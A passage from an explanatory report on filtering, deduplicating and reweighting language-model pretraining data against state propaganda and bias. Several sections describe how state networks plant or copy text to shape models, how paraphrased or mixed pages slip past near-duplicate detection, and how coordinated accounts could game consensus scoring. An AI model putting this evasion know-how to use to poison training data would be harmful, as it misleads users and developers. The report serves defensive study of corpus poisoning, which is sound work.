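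Newer filters also favour some writers. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues describe FineWeb-Edu as a subset of the web corpus FineWeb that a classifier based on Llama 3 70B selected for educational value. *Apertus* (2025), the report on the Swiss model, mentions a looser version that keeps about 33% of the pages and a stricter one that keeps about 10%.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) found African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, in 0.03% of documents in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, about a thirtieth of the share. Their detector makes many mistakes. When native speakers checked texts it had flagged in another corpus, they found features of the variety in fewer than half. But the detector was the same for both FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, so its mistakes probably don't explain such a large drop. In a separate test on web text, 13 of 16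 filters were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans.

Filters for offensive text have a similar problem. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) examined sentences that at least one of four common filters had flagged. One filter, a list of sexual words, flagged 77% of the sentences in this set that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged a slightly higher share of the sentences that mentioned cisgender people. Two students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The figure for a whole corpus could be lower, because the sample deliberately included many cases where the automatic systems disagreed.

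Quality filters don't reliably remove harmful text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reports on one that removed 45% of all sentences but left 69% of those that other filters had classed as harmful. Removing 45% of sentences at random would have left about 55% of the harmful ones.

Filtering seems to have a limited effect on a corpus's political content. Ceron and colleagues compared corpora with different filters and found similar political content overall, although the kinds of site each side's text came from differed.

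### Lists of unreliable domains

A list of unreliable domains is more direct, because it is based on judgements about sources, but such lists are short. *CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) combined two public lists and got 2,672 domains. Gururangan and colleagues counted 311,000 domains in one corpus of pages popular on Reddit. One percent of those domains supplied 75% of the documents, so a short list can cover the biggest outlets but will miss most small sites.

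*CrediBench* (2025) tries to predict the credibility of domains that nobody has rated. It uses monthly web crawls to map the links between domains, then trains models on the links, the text and how both change over time. The models sort credible from unreliable domains with 85% accuracy, compared with 56% for earlier methods. But the 662,000 labelled domains include phishing and malware sites, which may be much easier to recognise than a well-written state news site.

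Copying is a bigger problem for any blocklist, because blocking an address doesn't block the same text elsewhere. The Alliance for Securing Democracy (2024) found word-for-word copies of RT articles on state-controlled or state-captured outlets in countries including Cambodia, Lebanon and Namibia. It also found RT articles on LinkedIn, Substack and Telegram. Blocking all of LinkedIn to keep out RT would also remove a lot of unrelated text. The Pravda network moves between domains and subdomains, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, so a fixed list soon goes out of date. Only 12% of the Chinese pages that matched state-coordinated text came from known government or news sites.

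GDI proposes removing only sites attributed to hostile states, using a list updated as new sites appear. In its test on Claude's web search, removing 191 sites cut the number of answers with those sites in the search results from 30 of 34 to one. But 10 answers agreed with the false claim in one condition and 13 in the other. Removing sites doesn't add reliable pages on the subject, and other sites may repeat the claim. GDI calls the list a partial solution.

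In *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025), NewsGuard says two filters "completely" clean affected models. NewsGuard supplies these filters, so the claim needs an independent test.

GDI also has a stake in its proposal because companies pay to license its exclusion list. An online encyclopedia entry, *Global Disinformation Index*, mentions this income and several accusations of political bias. The dispute has reached the US government, which used an immigration policy to ban GDI's chief executive, Clare Melford, from travelling there. In July 2026 a federal court put that policy on hold, according to the Global Disinformation Index.

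Limiting a list to state-run sites would avoid part of this dispute, because it is easier to establish who owns a site than whether its coverage is fair. Somebody would still have to decide which states count as hostile. Publishing the checked claims behind each rating would at least let critics dispute specific errors.

### Removing duplicates

Near-copies are the clearest sign of coordination in a corpus, because independent writers rarely write the same long run of words. A developer can remove the copies without deciding which account is right. In the case of the burst pressure vessel, removing 39 of the 40 copies of the ministry's script cuts its share of the accounts from 95% to 33%.

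A common method lists every run of, say, five words in each document and measures the overlap between two documents A and B:

J = (runs in both A and B) / (runs in either A or B)

Comparing every pair of pages on the web would take far too long, so programs compute a short fingerprint for each page. At any given position, two fingerprints agree with probability J. In one typical set-up, a program compares 14 groups of eight positions and treats two pages as duplicates if all eight positions agree in at least one group. This happens with probability

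1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴

At an overlap of 0.75, the program catches 77% of pairs. At an overlap of one third, it catches 0.2%.

Overlap can easily fall that low. If two pages share a 300-word script and each adds 300 words of its own, J is about 300/900, or one third. Much of the Chinese state-coordinated text in CulturaX was on mixed pages like these, which may be why deduplication missed it. Changing every tenth word of a script has the same effect. Each change breaks five of every ten runs, so half survive and J is again one third.

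A language model can rewrite a script far more thoroughly, and do it forty times at almost no cost. To catch such rewrites, a developer could compare the meaning of documents instead of their wording. But two reporters who independently watched the same event will also write articles with much the same meaning. A filter that treated those articles as duplicates would delete independent confirmation, the best evidence a corpus has about what happened. After a good paraphrase, the remaining clues to copying are shared mistakes, odd details in common and suspiciously similar publication times.

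The index that Altemir Mariñas and colleagues built for Apertus supports approximate matching, so a researcher who already has a text can search for lightly altered versions of it.

Some developers remove duplicate documents and then add copies back. FineWeb-2-HQ, one of the corpora used for Apertus, adds up to eight copies of documents that were both abundant in the crawl and highly rated for quality. A document may be abundant because many people found it useful, or because a ministry told forty sites to publish it. The ministry's text has a good chance of passing the quality filter because it is formal and well spelled. It would be safer to keep one copy and record how many there were and where they appeared.

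### Mixture weights

Developers also set weights for broad categories of text, such as Wikipedia, computer code or forum posts. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, define the task as finding the weights π that minimise

L_val( θ(π) )

where θ(π) is the model that results from training with those weights and L_val is its loss on a separate set of test documents. Training a full model for every possible π would be far too expensive, so the methods use small models as stand-ins.

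Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, use two small models:

1. They train a reference model on the original mixture.
2. They train a second small model and repeatedly compare the two. The excess loss λ_i is how much worse the second model predicts category i than the reference model does.
3. After each comparison, they multiply each category's weight by e^{λ_i} and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
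4. They average the weights over the whole run and use them to train the large model.

Suppose three categories start with equal weights and have excess losses of 0.5, 0.1 and 0. After one step, their weights are 44%, 29% and 27%. The method gives more weight to text that the second model could still learn to predict better.

Xie and colleagues applied this to The Pile, a public corpus with 22 categories. The resulting mixture weighted some categories very differently from the original. It raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average test accuracy by 6.5 points, and the model matched the original mixture's accuracy after 2.6 times fewer training steps.

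| Category | Original weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Biomedical papers (PubMed Central) | 10.7% | 0.5% |
| Scientific preprints | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Generated mathematics problems | 2.0% | 0.2% |

DoReMi cut the weight of biomedical papers by 95%, for reasons unrelated to their reliability. Its developers suggest the weight fell because a model needs few examples of text that is either very easy or very hard to predict. By the same logic, DoReMi might give a state news agency less weight, but only because its text was repetitive.

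The weights aren't very stable either. A different category gained the most weight when the stand-in model was larger. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) finds that noise in the measured losses can make DoReMi's weights swing widely during a run.

The method behind Olmo 3, described in *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026), instead chooses the weights that should make correct answers most probable, on average, across 52 tests of mathematics, programming and common sense. In an experiment with 64 categories, its best mixture did about 12% better than weighting each category by its size. None of the tests covers questions such as which side broke a ceasefire, so the weights could improve a model's accuracy on them only by accident.

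In principle, a developer could choose the weights to match a set of disputed but independently settled facts. The weights would then depend on anchors, though only for the subjects that the set covered. Even then, reweighting sources A and B could only move the model's default between 20% and 90%, because every weighted average of the two rates lies between them.

### Agreement across opposed groups

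Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, uses a different kind of weighting. Contributors write notes beneath misleading posts and rate each other's notes as helpful or unhelpful. A simple vote would let the larger political camp decide. X instead looks for notes that people with opposing viewpoints both rate as helpful. The model predicts user u's rating of note n as

rating ≈ μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

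Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the user is and f_u is the user's viewpoint. The note's viewpoint is f_n, and i_n is its support beyond what viewpoint explains. The program has no labels for who is on the left or the right. It estimates the viewpoints and the cross-viewpoint support together from the ratings alone, as *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains. X publishes the notes with a high enough i_n.

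Suppose 90 users have viewpoint −1 and 10 have viewpoint +1, all are equally generous (i_u = 0), and μ is 0.5. They rate two notes.

| | Note 1 | Note 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful, according to the 90 | 100% | 80% |
| Helpful, according to the 10 | 0% | 70% |
| Simple vote | 90% | 79% |
| Note's viewpoint, f_n | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| Support beyond viewpoint, i_n | 0 | 0.25 |

For note 2, the model predicts 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.8 for the first group and 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.7 for the second. Note 1 wins the simple vote, but viewpoint explains all of its support, so the model ranks note 2 higher.

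The same model could apply to a corpus, with sources in place of users and claims in place of notes. Forty sites that always printed the same script would share one viewpoint, so their agreement alone wouldn't give a claim a high i_n. Nobody appears to have published a test of this on training text. Applying the model would be harder than on X, because a program would first have to extract the claims from each page. Most sources also never mention most claims, and their silence doesn't mean they reject them.

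The model can't detect a mistake that both sides share. If left-wing and right-wing newspapers all exaggerate the size of the crowd at a march, the exaggerated figure gets a high i_n. As before, only an anchor can reveal a bias common to every source. The model can also penalise a true note. Note 1, for example, might correctly report an election result that the losing side refuses to accept.

A single number for viewpoint may also be too crude. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X uses one "to avoid overfitting". The paper refits the model with two dimensions to test whether one is enough. If people disagree about both economics and a foreign war, a note could win support from both economic camps but from only one side on the war.

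Finally, a campaign could pose as both sides. Some of its accounts could spend months rating notes as conservatives do and others as liberals do, then all support the same note. *Gaming Consensus* (2026), which studies coordinated manipulation of such systems, mentions that X looks for cliques of users who rate the same notes. A state could use the same trick on a corpus by running fake news sites on both sides of another country's politics.

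### Parts of a model that can be switched off

Filtering requires deciding permanently, before training, which documents to exclude. Another approach is to train on everything but confine what the model learns from certain documents to parts of the model that can be removed later.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from which a collection of documents can be removed after training. The model is a mixture of experts, a network whose layers contain several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each token. The team first trains an ordinary model on public text. The owner of a separate collection, such as a news archive, then gets a copy of the model with one extra expert and trains only that expert and its entry in the router. Afterwards the team combines the experts into one model. Deleting an expert and its router entry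 removes everything the model learned from that collection, because training on those documents changed no other part of the model.

The researchers tested this with seven collections, including news, Reddit posts, academic papers and code. The combined model averaged 52.4 across 31 tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on unrelated tasks.

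The guarantee covers documents, not the claims they contain. If a ministry's script appears in the news archive and also on a machinery company's website in the public text, removing the news expert leaves the second copy's influence in place. The method also requires too many parameters and too much training to give each of thousands of outlets its own expert. With eight experts, a model that began with 7 billion parameters grew to 37 billion, and each new expert needed 50 billion tokens of training. One expert for all of a country's state media would be more practical.

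Gradient routing works inside a single network. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes masks that control which parts of the network each piece of text can update during training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) develops the idea for text that a developer may want a model to forget:

- Text to be forgotten doesn't update the parameters that the developer plans to keep.
- On ordinary text, the network practises working with the removable parameters set to zero.
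- After training, the developer sets those parameters to zero permanently.

The original method blocked the learning signal as it passed through the network, which disturbed learning in other parts and still let some knowledge leak into them. The newer method blocks only the updates to the protected parameters.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts this to an already trained mixture-of-experts model. It adds new knowledge of a hazardous subject only to designated experts. Meanwhile, the original experts train on ordinary text without access to the designated ones, so their existing hazardous knowledge fades.

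All this work on routing gradients is about removing capabilities, and it hasn't been tested on slant. Slant is probably harder to remove cleanly, because slanted text also contains facts. Switching off the part of a model trained on the union's newsletter would remove the habit of blaming management, but also the fact that management had twice postponed maintenance. A removable part may be more useful for measuring slant than for removing it. A developer could ask the same questions with the part trained on a state's media switched on and then off, and see which answers depend on it. They couldn't make that comparison with a single fixed model.

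### The costs of filtering

Filtering harms small languages first. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) finds that the amount of text about different regions in FineWeb and its multilingual companion varies by a factor of more than 100, so a strict filter may leave very little about some places. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Common Corpus* that filtering tools also tend to work badly outside English.

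Apertus's developers filtered toxic text in nine languages and left text in small languages unfiltered. This protects coverage of the small languages, but they are also the ones a single publisher can most easily dominate.

Giving small languages more weight has a similar drawback. A common rule, which Chen, Miao and colleagues describe, raises each language's share to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. With T = 3.33, the value used for two well-known multilingual models, a language with 1% of the text in a two-language corpus gets 20% of the training. If one government controls most of what appears in that language, the weight of the text it controls also rises twentyfold.

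Choosing text by licence instead of quality can also favour governments. Langlais and colleagues collected about 2 trillion tokens that are out of copyright or openly licensed. Financial, legal and administrative documents in the public domain make up about a fifth of the total, mostly because governments and public bodies publish so much freely reusable text.

Filtering can also remove what a model needs to recognise propaganda. A model trained without the false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine can't recognise a new version returned by a web search. Articles that debunk a story quote it, so a crude filter may delete those too. On an obscure subject, filtering may even increase the proportion of planted pages. In the earlier example of a village with 250 planted pages and 20 honest ones, if a filter catches 90% of the planted pages but also removes 19 of the honest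 ones because they are short and badly written, the planted share rises from 93% to 96% (25 of the remaining 26 pages).

Developers could instead keep the propaganda and add text that explains it. In the experiments with stories about AI, adding favourable text changed the models more than removing text did, which gives some reason to try this. Developers could also train a removable expert on the propaganda. Shi and colleagues suggest doing this with toxic text, so that the expert could be left on for a program that detects abuse and switched off for the general public.

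The people who design a filter also have a slant, which enters through their choice of trusted documents, their list of unreliable sites or the tests that set the weights. A classifier trained on another language model's ratings can also pass on that model's preferences. Gururangan and colleagues argue that no corpus is truly general-purpose, because every selection favours some people's idea of good writing. Developers could make their choices easier to check by publishing the share of text each filter kept from each source. Outsiders could then calculate how much the filter had changed each source's weight, even without seeing the text.
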